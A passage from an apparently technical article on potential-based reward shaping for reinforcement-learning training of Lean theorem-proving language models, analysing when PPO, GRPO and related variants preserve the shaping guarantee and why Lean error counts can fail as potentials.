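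To see why, suppose a move raises the potential from 0.2 to 0.5 and earns no ordinary reward, with γ = 1 and α = 0.5. A shaped learner whose estimates all start at 0 receives a shaping reward of 0.3, so its estimate for the move rises by 0.15. An unshaped learner whose estimates start at 0.2 in the old state and 0.5 in the new one has an error of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so its estimate also rises by 0.15. Wiewiora proves by induction that all later updates match too. The two learners' estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so both choose actions with the same probabilities under all the usual selection rules. The result extends to Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, and to other methods that learn from the difference between successive estimates.

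This head start can help because the estimates determine which actions the learner tries. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that when an agent has to find a goal and its initial estimates are too low, reaching the goal for the first time can take time exponential in the number of states and actions. Optimistic estimates reduce this to polynomial time if transitions are deterministic. Optimism therefore helps exploration in Q-learning, but it can add noise in a policy-gradient method.

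A whole-proof prover gets no such help. It samples tokens from its own probabilities, and the potential is used only after the proof is finished, as part of the weight on text the model has already written, so it can't direct the prover towards an untried proof.

### Why PPO's advantages stay the same

PPO's critic resembles Q-learning's table of estimates. If V̂(s) is its prediction from prefix s, PPO computes at each step

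δₜ = rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ),

the reward plus the change in the prediction. It estimates a token's advantage by adding up δ from that token onwards, multiplying each later term by a further factor of γλ. Schulman and colleagues introduced this method, in which λ is a setting between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the sum is the return minus the critic's prediction, and at λ = 0 only the first δ remains. They point out that δₜ is itself a shaped reward, with the critic's prediction as the potential. PPO therefore already shapes its rewards, and a trainer who adds Φ is adding a second potential.

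Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PROMPTMINER*, work out what the second potential does. Subtract Φ from the critic's predictions, and the shaped δ is

rₜ + γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) + γ[V̂(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ₊₁)] − [V̂(sₜ) − Φ(sₜ)] = δₜ.

Every potential cancels within a single step, so shaping leaves the estimated advantages unchanged for every sample and every λ. This is stronger than Gupta and colleagues' result, which concerns only the average. The cancellation depends on shifting the critic by exactly −Φ.

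Their application is much like whole-proof generation. Given an image, a model writes a text prompt to reproduce it, and receives a reward only after an image generator has turned the complete prompt into a picture. The potential measures how well the partial prompt matches the original image, and it drops to zero at the end. Li, Zhang and colleagues report that shaping made training converge faster, although algebraically, exact shaping with a shifted critic changes nothing.

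They resolve this by attributing any speed-up to the learning process, for instance to a better starting point for the critic. Many implementations add the shaping rewards but leave the critic unshifted. If such a critic initially predicts 0 everywhere, δ is just the shaped reward, and the first tactic in the table above gets a δ of +0.3 from the start. An unshaped learner whose critic starts at Φ would get the same δ. The benefit fades as the critic learns to predict the shaped returns. This is close to Wiewiora's result, with the critic in place of the Q-table. It suggests that a trainer with a good estimate of each prefix's value could initialise the critic with that estimate instead of shaping the rewards.

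GRPO has no critic to initialise. To give different parts of a proof different credit, it needs value estimates from somewhere else.

### Estimating value by sampling

Kazemnejad and colleagues estimate the value of a prefix by sampling K continuations of it from the model itself and taking the share that succeed. With text, this only requires pasting in the prefix, whereas a physical environment would have to be returned to an earlier state. The credit for a step is the estimated value after it minus the estimated value before it, plus any reward. These estimates are noisy but right on average, even with K = 1, so the average update stays correct.

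VinePPO was tested with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on competition problems (MATH) and easier school problems (GSM8K). The models wrote solutions in ordinary language and received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. With nine continuations per value estimate, VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and several other methods, which trained on the same number of main solutions. Each training iteration took up to twice as long as PPO's for the larger model and up to five times as long for the smaller one. But VinePPO needed fewer iterations, so it matched PPO's best accuracy about 1.5 times faster with the larger model and 3 times faster with the smaller one.

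Kazemnejad and colleagues also examined why PPO did worse. They tested whether its critic could pick the highest-value step from five possible next steps, using 256 continuations per prefix as a reference. For most of training, the critic picked correctly at close to the chance rate, even though its overall predictions scored well on a standard measure of fit. Its errors also grew later in the solution, perhaps because early steps resemble the training data and later ones are more varied. A critic can therefore predict quite well which problems the model will solve and still be of little use for assigning credit within a solution.

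Most steps barely changed the chance of success. In one solution, a single step provided the key insight, and the model always finished correctly after it. This suggests that assigning credit to individual steps could help, because GRPO gives the decisive step no more weight than the routine ones.

### What the estimates cost

In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether such estimates are worth the computation. They also used natural-language mathematics problems, not Lean proofs. Their main experiments trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on MATH problems with numeric answers. They cut each solution into six segments at fixed positions and sampled four continuations from each cut. Each segment's credit was the change in estimated value across it, which they added to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

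After the same number of updates, this method was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than GRPO with an outcome reward alone. When both methods generated the same number of tokens, it was 14.3 points less accurate. With equal training time, it was 7.8 points less accurate. This gap is smaller because continuations only have to be generated and scored, while most of GRPO's training time goes to updates.

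The continuations used 91% of all generated tokens, as expected. Continuations from five evenly spaced cuts are on average half as long as the solution, so the 20 continuations together contain about ten times as much text as the solution the model trains on. With a budget of 12.25 million tokens, the method made 50 updates, compared with 584 for outcome-only GRPO.

Singh and colleagues then tried cheaper estimates. The table gives accuracy in points relative to outcome-only GRPO:

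| Source of the value estimates | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −14.3 | −7.8 |
| Two continuations per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| One continuation per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Learned critic, credit is the change in value | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Learned critic, credit is the outcome minus the value | +0.7 | −0.7 |

The last row tests R − Φ(sₜ) directly, using a predicted value as the potential, but again adds the result to the GRPO advantage. The critic was a simple regression on the model's internal activations and needed no continuations. At equal tokens it gave a small lead, which appeared only at the final evaluation, and counting the time spent fitting the critic turned that lead into a small deficit. A better critic might do more, since at the start of training this one explained only about a quarter of the variance in the values (its squared error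 was 0.057, against a variance of 0.076).

The deficit depends on the set-up. When solutions could be up to 768 tokens long instead of 380, and training lasted as long as outcome-only GRPO took to use up its token budget, the version with four continuations was 3.3 points behind. A variant modelled on VinePPO was 1.1 points behind. Singh and colleagues don't present this variant as a replication, because VinePPO sampled nine continuations at every reasoning step and started from models already fine-tuned on the task.

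Both papers report that sampled values make each update better. They differ mainly in what they count and what they compare with. Kazemnejad and colleagues compare timings with PPO, which has to train a large critic, while Singh and colleagues compare them with GRPO, which doesn't train one. The comparison with GRPO is more relevant for provers, since many already train with it.

In a separate study, Singh and colleagues varied the weight of the extra credit. They compared methods after equal numbers of training iterations and measured accuracy on each model's most probable answers. They centred and rescaled the credit within each solution, so it was no longer a plain change in value. Accuracy was within 3 points of outcome-only GRPO at weights of 1 or less, but 12.4 points lower at a weight of 5. In the high-weight runs, accuracy fell from 25% to 12% while the model drifted about 30 times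 as far from its starting point as in the low-weight runs. The extra credit still pointed in almost the same direction as an independent estimate of the right update. Singh and colleagues think the model over-optimised the extra credit.

Some of the experiments' 1,668 runs on six models tested a different use of value. In these runs, a critic predicted the model's chance of solving each problem before the model wrote anything, and training favoured problems with a predicted chance near one half. At equal tokens, this improved accuracy by 1.7 points on one small model and 0.8 on another, but showed no clear gain on the other four with the same set of problems. Raising the initial learning rate of ordinary GRPO improved accuracy nearly as much. The critic's prediction estimates what a trainer would use as Φ(theorem). It cancels out of GRPO entirely when used as a shaping reward, but it can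 still help to decide which theorems to train on.

### What carries over to Lean

The derivations don't depend on the kind of text, so they apply to Lean proofs unchanged, though they would probably take more compute. For a proof with 40 tactics of equal length, sampling nine continuations from each of the 39 points between tactics produces 351 continuations. Their combined length is about 175 full proofs, and Lean has to check all 351. Sampling at fewer points would take less compute but make the credit coarser.

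Hard theorems also make the estimates less informative. If the model completes a prefix 1% of the time, four continuations all fail 96% of the time, and the estimated value is then 0. Two prefixes with success rates of 1% and 3% would usually get the same estimate. The method works well only where some prefixes have a substantial chance of success, which is where outcome rewards already provide some signal.

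A learned value avoids this sampling during training. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict how much text remains after any prefix, using only the lengths of sampled responses as training data. They define the value to be zero at the end of every response, which is the terminal condition that shaping requires. They propose using the network as a baseline and as a potential, but leave reinforcement learning to future work. Remaining length also doesn't measure a proof's chance of success, since a hopeless proof can be close to its end.

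*REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) trains a 1.7-billion-parameter model to propose Lean tactics and predict the value of proof states. The predictions guide a tree search that runs tactics as it goes, so their success there doesn't show that they would work as a baseline for whole proofs.

*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) tests a bonus that resembles shaping. If Lean accepts a proof, the final reward includes a score based on how each tactic changes the number of open goals. This bonus gave slightly worse results than plain success and failure rewards, as did one based on how powerful the tactics were. A third bonus, based on the number of tactics, gave slightly better results. All three change which accepted proofs earn the most, so the experiment provides little evidence about potential-based shaping.

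*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* comes closer. It interprets its tactic-level credit as a discrete approximation of shaping in which the potential is the probability that a prefix can become a valid proof. The researchers also tried credit based on returns, but training became unstable. They attribute this to returns needing a value function or another estimator to control their scale and variance. They therefore kept the outcome advantage and added rewards for individual tactics, without summing those rewards to the end of the proof.

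## Which training algorithms break the guarantee?

With γ = 1 and a terminal potential of zero, shaping leaves the average update unchanged if each token's weight is R − Φ(sₜ), the outcome reward minus the potential of the prefix before that token. A trainer gets this weight by summing the shaped rewards from that token to the end of the proof. Much training code rescales the rewards before summing them or skips the sum, which can change what the model learns even when the potential is correct.

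### Subtracting the mean from every step

In its outcome form, GRPO gives each proof a single reward, so subtracting the group mean cancels the shaping. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a form for process supervision, where every reasoning step has its own reward. This form pools the step rewards of all the solutions in a group, subtracts the pool's mean from each reward and divides by the pool's standard deviation. A token's advantage is the sum of these normalised rewards from its own step to the last. Shaping relies on summing the rewards, but subtracting the mean from each one changes the sum by an amount that depends on how many steps remain.

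Suppose the model samples two proofs of a theorem with Φ(theorem) = 0.3, one with 3 tactics and one with 9, and Lean rejects both. The shaping rewards add up to −0.3 in each proof, so the pool holds 12 rewards with a mean of −0.6/12 = −0.05. Subtracting −0.05 adds 0.05 to every step:

| | Proof with 3 tactics | Proof with 9 tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of shaping rewards | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Added by subtracting the mean | 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 | 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 |
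| Total | −0.15 | +0.15 |

Training now makes the opening of the longer proof more likely and the opening of the shorter one less likely, although both proofs failed. Subtracting the mean has the same effect as giving the model a reward of 0.05 for every tactic it writes.

If μ is the pool's mean and k is the number of steps left, the weight before scaling is R − Φ(sₜ) − kμ. The potential Φ(sₜ) is already fixed when the model chooses its next token, but k depends on what the model writes afterwards, so kμ is not a baseline.

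If Φ(theorem) = 0, each proof's shaping rewards add up to zero, so they don't affect μ. A trainer can do this by subtracting Φ(theorem) from the potential of every prefix and leaving the terminal potential at zero. But an outcome reward placed in the same pool causes a similar problem even without shaping. If Lean accepts the 3-tactic proof and rejects the 9-tactic proof, μ is 1/12 and the totals are 0.75 and −0.75. If it accepts the 9-tactic proof instead, that proof's total is only 0.25.

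The problem largely disappears when every attempt has the same number of steps, because k is then known in advance. *SocialRL* (2026), which trains language models on multi-turn interactions, analyses this case. It proves that as the group size G grows, GRPO's update approaches the direction of the true policy gradient, with an error proportional to 1/G. This condition rarely holds for provers, because proofs of the same theorem usually differ in their number of tactics.

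Subtracting the mean makes more sense for the rewards in *DeepSeekMath*, where a trained model scores each step. If every step scored 0.8, a nine-step solution would get 7.2 in total and a three-step solution 2.4, and subtracting the mean would remove the longer solution's advantage. Shaping rewards don't need this correction because they already have the same sum for any number of steps. On two benchmarks in *DeepSeekMath*, a 1.3-billion-parameter model did better with the process form than with the outcome form.

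It is safer to normalise only the verdicts, as outcome-form GRPO does, and then subtract Φ(sₜ). Setting Φ(theorem) to zero also helps, because the potential then measures only how the outlook has changed since the start of the proof and doesn't repeat the group mean.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change which of the two failed proofs above gets the positive total, but it can give a tiny potential a large effect. Suppose the potential stays at 0.3 until each proof ends. The 12 shaping rewards are then ten zeros and two values of −0.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.11, so the totals of −0.15 and +0.15 become −1.34 and +1.34. Making the potential a hundred times smaller shrinks the rewards and their standard deviation by the same factor, so the divided totals stay the same. They are larger in magnitude than the outcome advantages of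 +1 and −1 that accepted and rejected proofs get in an evenly split group.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found that this kind of amplification can ruin training. The experiments used language-model agents in simulated environments, including household tasks that gave a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. At each step the agent also predicted features of its next observation and earned 0.1 times the change in its prediction accuracy. These bonuses telescope, so they change an episode's total by at most 0.1. But the training code normalised them over a pool of up to 200 steps from four episodes. When all four episodes failed, the rewards in the pool differed only because of these bonuses and a small penalty for invalid actions.

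All eleven runs that kept both the bonus and the division by the standard deviation throughout training collapsed. The household agents settled into situations that were easy to predict, so they predicted almost perfectly but almost never completed the task. Reducing the factor of 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 did not prevent this. Removing only the division brought performance back to the level of agents trained without the bonus, but no higher.

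The 1999 theorem did not strictly cover this bonus, because the potential scored the agent's own predictions and was not fixed at zero at the end. The result therefore does not test correct shaping. Wang's agents without the bonus also had the division and the penalty for invalid actions, but they did not collapse. The result still shows that a bonus with a small total can be unsafe if the algorithm rescales each step.

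With outcome rewards alone, the division is much less harmful. Singh and colleagues prove that, for any one prompt, the average outcome-only GRPO update is a positive multiple of the gradient of the success rate p. The multiple varies between prompts and is approximately 1/√(p(1 − p)) for large groups, so a theorem that the model proves 10% of the time gets about 1.7 times the weight of one it proves half the time.

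Ge (2026, *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*) defends this reweighting as an adaptive step size and proves that it can speed up convergence. In Ge's experiments, it improved results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters but made no clear difference at 7 billion. These findings support keeping the division for verdicts, but not applying it to shaping rewards in groups where every proof fails.

### Dividing by the length of the proof

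GRPO's objective also divides each proof's contribution by its length L in tokens. With shaping, the weight on a token becomes (R − Φ(sₜ))/L. Since L depends on tokens the model has not yet written, Φ(sₜ)/L is not a baseline, and its effect on the gradient no longer averages to zero.

The smallest example is a first token that decides between a proof of one token and a proof of three, with equal probability. Lean rejects both, and the starting potential is 0.3. Suppose a small change in a parameter would move 0.01 of probability from the long proof to the short one. The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for the short proof and −0.02 for the long one:

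| | Short proof | Long proof | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +0.02 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Weight, no division | −0.3 | −0.3 | |
| Update, no division | −0.006 | +0.006 | 0 |
| Weight, divided by length | −0.3 | −0.1 | |
| Update, divided by length | −0.006 | +0.002 | −0.002 |

With the division, training gradually favours the longer proof, though neither proof works. A negative potential, such as minus the number of open goals, would favour the shorter one. Subtracting the group's mean return would remove the effect at the first token, because all the proofs start from the same prefix, but not at later tokens, where the prefixes have different potentials.

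Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found this length bias in GRPO without any shaping. Dividing by length gives shorter correct answers a bigger boost per token. It also gives longer wrong answers a smaller penalty per token, so the model drifts towards longer wrong answers. They note that the same analysis applies to process rewards.

Their remedy, Dr. GRPO, replaces the length with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, and removes the division by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with both methods. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on the test sets much shorter without reducing reasoning performance.

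The same division can also turn up in code for algorithms whose published formula doesn't include it. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source implementations of PPO and found that every one divided by response length, contrary to PPO's formula. They suspect that the habit came from pretraining code, where all sequences are packed to the same length and the divisor is therefore a constant. A trainer who relies on shaping should check the loss function in the code itself. (If PPO's critic is shifted by exactly −Φ, shaping leaves the advantages unchanged, so dividing by length can't make the potential matter.)

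*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that GRPO's length bias is modest because positive and negative examples roughly balance within an update. It finds a larger effect in GSPO, a variant that compares the probabilities of whole responses instead of single tokens. But GRPO's balance comes from subtracting the group mean, and shaping can upset it. When every proof in a group fails, ordinary GRPO has zero advantages and so no length bias. Subtracting a positive potential from each token's return makes all the weights in that group negative, so they don't balance.

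DAPO, another variant of GRPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, as *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes. All tokens in a group then have the same divisor, but a long proof still increases it. In the example above, with a group of two proofs, the average update shrinks from −0.002 to −0.001. It shrinks further in larger groups, where each proof has less influence on the total.

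Only a divisor that doesn't depend on the sampled proofs removes the bias completely. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes noisier updates as the drawback of Dr. GRPO's two changes.

### Crediting each step with its own reward

Some methods weight each tactic by its own shaping reward, Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ), without adding the later rewards. The verdict then affects only the last tactic's weight.

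This can reverse the lesson. Take a goal "p and q", with minus the number of open goals as the potential. The model is equally likely to split the goal, which in this example always leads to an accepted proof, or to apply a useless rewrite, which never does:

| | Split the goal | Useless rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward at the end | 1 | 0 |
| Open goals before and after | 1 → 2 | 1 → 1 |
| Tactic's own shaping reward | −1 | 0 |
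| Shaped return | 2 | 1 |

The split's return is 1 higher than the rewrite's, which matches the difference between their verdicts. But the rewrite's own reward is 1 higher than the split's, so training on each tactic's own reward would teach the model to avoid the split, the correct tactic.

Averaged over all the ways the model might finish the proof, a tactic's return is V(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ), where V is the current model's value, and its own reward is Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ). The Φ(sₜ) term is a baseline in both, so it drops out of the average update, leaving V(sₜ₊₁) for the return and Φ(sₜ₊₁) for the tactic's own reward. If Φ is the current model's value, the two kinds of credit match, and a tactic's own reward gives the true gradient with less noise. With any other potential, the model generally learns to reach prefixes with a high Φ, whether or not they lead to proofs.

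Even a potential that was once correct can become misleading. Suppose an earlier version of the model completed prefix A 10% of the time and prefix B 30%, and the current model completes A 60% of the time and B still 30%. Training on the old values would favour the tactic that leads to B, although the current model completes A twice as often.

The rewards can do considerable harm even though they add up to a fixed total. Singh and colleagues give a two-token example in which the potential goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, so the tokens' own rewards are +1 and −1. If the trainer applied the total of zero to the whole proof, nothing would change. Crediting the tokens separately makes the first more likely and the second less likely, which no single weight on the whole proof could do.

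In this example, the returns are 0 for the first token and −1 for the second. These returns also change the model, but they only add noise, because any other second token from the same prefix would have the same −1 subtracted from its return, and these updates cancel over many samples. The first token's reward of +1 does not cancel, because a different first token might have led to a prefix with a potential of 0 and earned no reward. The later −1 applies only to the second token, so it does not offset the first token's +1.

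Less noise is still an attraction. Singh and colleagues measured an update's efficiency by combining how well it points towards higher accuracy with how noisy it is. At the start of training, crediting each segment with the change in a learned critic's prediction was 1.36 times as efficient per generated token as outcome-only GRPO. Subtracting the prediction from the outcome was only 1.15 times as efficient, although it did slightly better in training.

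PPO's λ sets the balance between the two kinds of credit. Errors in the critic bias the update at λ = 0 but not at λ = 1, so a trainer who doubts the potential can move λ towards 1, though this makes the updates noisier.

### Potentials that change during training

The most useful potential for a prover is the current model's value, which changes as the model learns, whereas the 1999 theorem assumes that each state's potential is fixed. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the theorem to changing potentials. If the agent enters state s at time t and the next state s′ at time t′, the shaping reward must be

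γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t).

When the agent leaves a state, it has to subtract the same number it added on arriving. Suppose a state's potential is 0.5 when the agent arrives and rises to 0.7 before it leaves. The two terms cancel if the agent subtracts 0.5, but subtracting 0.7 leaves a penalty of 0.2 for having passed through the state. The agent would then learn to avoid states whose potential is rising.

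Devlin and Kudenko tested the result with potentials that never stop changing. A Q-learning agent had to cross a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. It lost 1 point per step and gained 100 at the goal. Each time it entered a position, that position received a new random potential between 0 and 50. Another version drew a random potential between 0 and the distance to the goal, which on average encouraged the agent to move away from the goal. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes, agents with either potential learned the 41-step route, though more slowly than agents without shaping.

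Wiewiora's equivalence between potential-based shaping and Q-value initialization fails when the potential changes during training, because the initial values can't include later changes. Müller and Kudenko rely on the shaping theorem's extension to changing potentials so that they can keep improving their image-based potential throughout training.

Potentials are easy to track for whole proofs because the trainer computes them after the proof is finished. If the trainer scores every prefix in a batch with the same frozen version of the potential, the terms cancel. It can then update the potential before the next batch.

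Mistakes are more likely when a trainer reuses stored proofs. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes two ways of handling stored steps. If the trainer keeps the old potential for the state the agent leaves but recomputes the potential for the state it enters, the shaping terms no longer cancel. If the trainer recomputes both with the current version of the potential, the shaping is valid for that version, although the learner faces a slightly different shaped task after each change. The critic's target therefore changes too, so a trainer who shifts PPO's critic by −Φ has to update the shift whenever Φ changes.

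Fitting the potential to the same proofs it will score causes a less obvious problem. A baseline must not depend on the tokens that come after its prefix, but a network trained on a proof's verdict depends on them indirectly, because the verdict does. In the extreme case, the network memorises the batch and predicts 1 for every prefix of an accepted proof and 0 for every prefix of a rejected one. Then R − Φ(sₜ) is zero everywhere, and the prover learns nothing. Singh and colleagues avoid this by fitting their critic only to solutions from earlier iterations.

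According to Devlin and Kudenko, the discount factor γ in the shaping reward must also match the one in the learner's own update. Code for training language models often uses γ = 1. If a trainer copies a shaping formula with γ = 0.99 into such code, the shaping subtracts 1% of the potential of each prefix after the first from the total reward. At a constant potential of 0.5, this lowers the total for a 100-step proof by about 0.5, which is half the reward for a correct proof, and the total for a 10-step proof by less than 0.05.

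### What survives in each algorithm

Clipping in PPO and GRPO can also break the guarantee. It removes the incentive to move a token's probability past a set limit in one round. The upper limit applies to tokens with positive weights and the lower limit to tokens with negative weights. Subtracting a potential can change a weight's sign, and therefore which limit applies, so updates that should cancel may not. This can't happen if the trainer makes only one update per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath*, because the probabilities have not yet moved.

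The table leaves clipping aside and assumes a terminal potential of zero and matching discount factors.

| Training rule | What survives of the guarantee | What fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with returns | The average update is unchanged | Nothing to fix |
| GRPO with one total reward per proof | Shaping cancels completely | Nothing to fix, but shaping has no effect |
| GRPO with normalised step rewards | The total depends on the number of steps | Normalise the verdicts alone, then subtract Φ(sₜ) |
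| Division by each proof's length, in GRPO and some PPO code | The potential no longer averages out | Divide by a constant |
| DAPO's division by the group's total length | A small bias, which shrinks in larger groups | Divide by a constant |
| Dr. GRPO with shaped returns | The direction of the average update is unchanged | Nothing to fix, but updates are noisier |
| Each step's own shaping reward | The average update is right if Φ is the current model's value, and generally biased otherwise | Add up the rewards to the end, or keep Φ up to date |
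| PPO with the critic shifted by −Φ | The advantages are unchanged | Update the shift whenever Φ changes |
| A potential that changes during training | The guarantee holds if each state's potential is the same on arrival and departure | Freeze Φ for each batch, and fit it only to earlier proofs |

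## Is the error count of a partial proof a function of the state?

The current model's chance of completing each prefix would make a good potential, but estimating it takes a lot of sampling. Getting error messages from Lean takes much less compute, so a trainer might use minus the error count instead, for example Φ = −0.1 × (number of errors), with a terminal potential of zero. The guarantee then holds only if nothing the model writes later can change a prefix's count, and that depends on what the trainer compiles.

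### Three ways to count

A trainer can get an error count for a prefix in three ways:

- The raw count (A) comes from compiling the prefix as it stands.
- The sorry count (B) comes from closing every open goal with `sorry` and then compiling. `sorry` is a placeholder that Lean accepts as a proof of anything, with a warning instead of an error.
- The hindsight count (C) comes from compiling the finished proof once and counting the errors that Lean places before the cut.

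The raw count and the sorry count depend only on the text before the cut. If the trainer fixes the Lean version, the library and the resource limits, the same prefix always gets the same number. Both counts are therefore legitimate potentials, even if they predict success poorly. The hindsight count needs no extra compilation, because the trainer already has to compile the finished proof to get the verdict. It is legitimate only if later text never changes the errors that Lean reports for the text before the cut.

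The following proof has three `have` steps, each of which proves an intermediate fact and gives it a name:

```
theorem steps (a b c d : Prop) (ha : a)
    (hab : a → b) (hbc : b → c) (hcd : c → d) : d := by
  have hb : b := by exact hab ha
  have hc : c := by exact hbc ha   -- wrong: hbc needs b
  have hd : d := by exact hcd hc
  exact hd
```

The second step is wrong because it applies "b implies c" to a proof of a. Lean reports a type error there but still makes `hc` available to the rest of the proof, so the remaining lines compile.

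| Text up to and including | Raw count (A) | Sorry count (B) | Hindsight count (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the statement and `by` | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `have hb` | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `have hc` | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| `have hd` | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| `exact hd` | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The raw count is one higher than the sorry count until the last line, because Lean also reports an error for the unfinished proof. (In training, the finished proof gets the terminal potential of zero, whatever its count.) The sorry count and the hindsight count agree on every line, but this doesn't show that the hindsight count is legitimate. For that, it must stay the same when the prefix is fixed and the rest of the proof changes.

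### Unfinished proofs

If the model stops after `have hd`, it has proved d under another name but never used it to close the goal. When the tactics run out, Lean checks for open goals and reports "unsolved goals" at the word `by`, on the line that states the theorem.

Cha and Gerbscheid (2025) discuss a small example on Lean's Zulip forum. The theorem is "p or q or r", and the only tactic, on the second line, reduces the goal to "q or r". The tactic succeeds, but Lean reports an error at line 1, column 47, the position of `by`. Gerbscheid explains that the error comes from the final check, not from the tactic.

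In the hindsight count, this error comes before every cut, so it adds 1 to the count of every prefix, including the one that contains only the theorem statement. A decision at the end of the proof therefore changes the potential of its first state.

Smaller blocks have the same problem. In a proof by cases, an arrow (`=>`) introduces the tactics for each case. If those tactics start on a new line, Lean puts the error message on the arrow, according to its source documentation, so an unfinished case adds an error above its first tactic.

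### Syntax errors

Now suppose that the last line is `exact (hd`, with no closing parenthesis. When the parser finds an error, it returns a partial result so that Lean can still give some feedback, as the Lean Language Reference explains. It then skips to the next keyword that starts a command, such as `theorem`, according to Lean's parser documentation.

The hindsight count can miss errors in the part of a proof that did parse, because by default Lean suppresses most errors from elaboration, the stage that runs the tactics, when parsing fails. Miller (2025) describes this behaviour on the Zulip forum. A theorem and its proof form a single command, so a missing parenthesis on the last line can hide the type error in the second `have`.

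The table gives the hindsight count for three proofs that are identical up to and including `have hd`:

| Text up to and including | Ends with `exact hd` | Stops after `have hd` | Ends with `exact (hd` |
|---|---|---|---|
| the statement and `by` | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| `have hb` | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| `have hc` | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| `have hd` | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The hindsight count is not a function of the state, because the prefix that ends with `have hd` gets a hindsight count of 1, 2 or 0 depending on what the model writes next. The prefix's raw count is always 2 and its sorry count is always 1.

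Lean can also report a syntax error well after the mistake that caused it. *End of proofs* (Massot, 2023) gives an example where a stray `[h]` at the end of line 3 produced an error on line 5, inside the next theorem. The error message was that `:=` was expected, which is unrelated to the mistake. In a shorter example, someone writes `assumption P`, although `assumption` takes no argument. Lean parses `assumption` as the whole proof, tries to parse `P` as a new command, and reports that it expected a command.

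A delay of this kind doesn't by itself make a count illegitimate. In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) created faulty proofs by replacing a theorem's name with that of a similar theorem, and they note that the error may surface far from the replaced name. The sorry count reflects such a mistake once the prefix contains enough text for Lean to detect it, so the signal is late but still a function of the prefix.

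### What the hindsight count would teach

All three versions of the proof fail, because the second `have` is wrong in each, so the outcome reward R is always 0. At the end of `have hd`, the model chooses how to continue, and REINFORCE weights that choice by R − Φ(sₜ). With Φ = −0.1 × (number of errors), the weights are:

| What the model writes next | Weight with the sorry count | Weight with the hindsight count |
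|---|---|---|
| `exact hd` | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| nothing (it stops) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| `exact (hd` | 0.1 | 0 |

With the sorry count, the weights are equal and their effects cancel over many samples. Training with the hindsight count favours stopping before the proof is finished. More errors lower the potential of the current prefix, so the potential's return to zero at the end looks like a bigger improvement, which raises the weight.

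The hindsight count also changes the total reward. The proof that stops early starts with a potential of −0.1, so its shaping rewards add up to +0.1. The other two start at 0, so theirs add up to 0. GRPO wouldn't cancel this difference, because the starting potential now varies between proofs of the same theorem.

Devlin and Kudenko's extension of the shaping theorem to changing potentials doesn't cover the hindsight count. Within any one proof, the count meets their requirement that each state have the same potential on arrival and departure. But their potentials depend on the state and the time, whereas the hindsight count also depends on choices the model hasn't made yet.

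*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* also reads errors from the finished proof. It treats a tactic as verified if the tactic doesn't appear in the error log. A syntax error near the end could therefore make an earlier mistake look verified, unless the training code turns off Lean's suppression of errors. (The option `showPartialSyntaxErrors` does this.)

### How Lean recovers from a failed tactic

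The mistake in the three-`have` proof added only one error, and the rest of the proof still ran, because the mistake was inside its own `by` block.

The Lean Language Reference's *The Tactic Language* compares a failed tactic to an exception, which travels outwards until something handles it. If a tactic fails directly in the main block, the rest of that block doesn't run. Lean logs the error and fills the open goal with `sorry`. A proof whose third tactic fails this way has one error, whatever tactics follow it.

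The raw error count may not change when a tactic fails. It is 1 before the failure because a goal is still open, and it is still 1 afterward because Lean reports the failed tactic but fills the goal with `sorry`, so it no longer reports the goal as unsolved. The sorry count goes from 0 to 1.

When the tactics for one case fail inside a `case` block, Lean closes that case with `sorry` and continues with the next, so the failure doesn't hide errors in later cases. It does the same for bullets, which set off the proof of a single goal. Three mistakes in separate cases can therefore produce three errors, even though the same number in a row in the main block produce only one.

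The error count can also depend on small differences in style. Van Doorn (2024), in *have tactic error recovery*, compared two ways of writing the same faulty step. When the step was in its own `by` block, Lean reported one error and continued. When the faulty term came directly after `:=`, Lean also reported an error on the next line, which was correct. Miller proposed a fix the same day, so the count for such a proof could change from one version of Lean to another.

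The library can also affect the count. According to a report on the Lean 4 issue tracker, the tactics `apply` and `exact` hide error messages if the imported code defines a second way to process the same syntax. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, defines one for `apply`. A trainer therefore has to use one fixed version of Lean and of the library before treating the count as a function of the prefix, and recompute stored counts after upgrading either.

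### Tactics that undo errors

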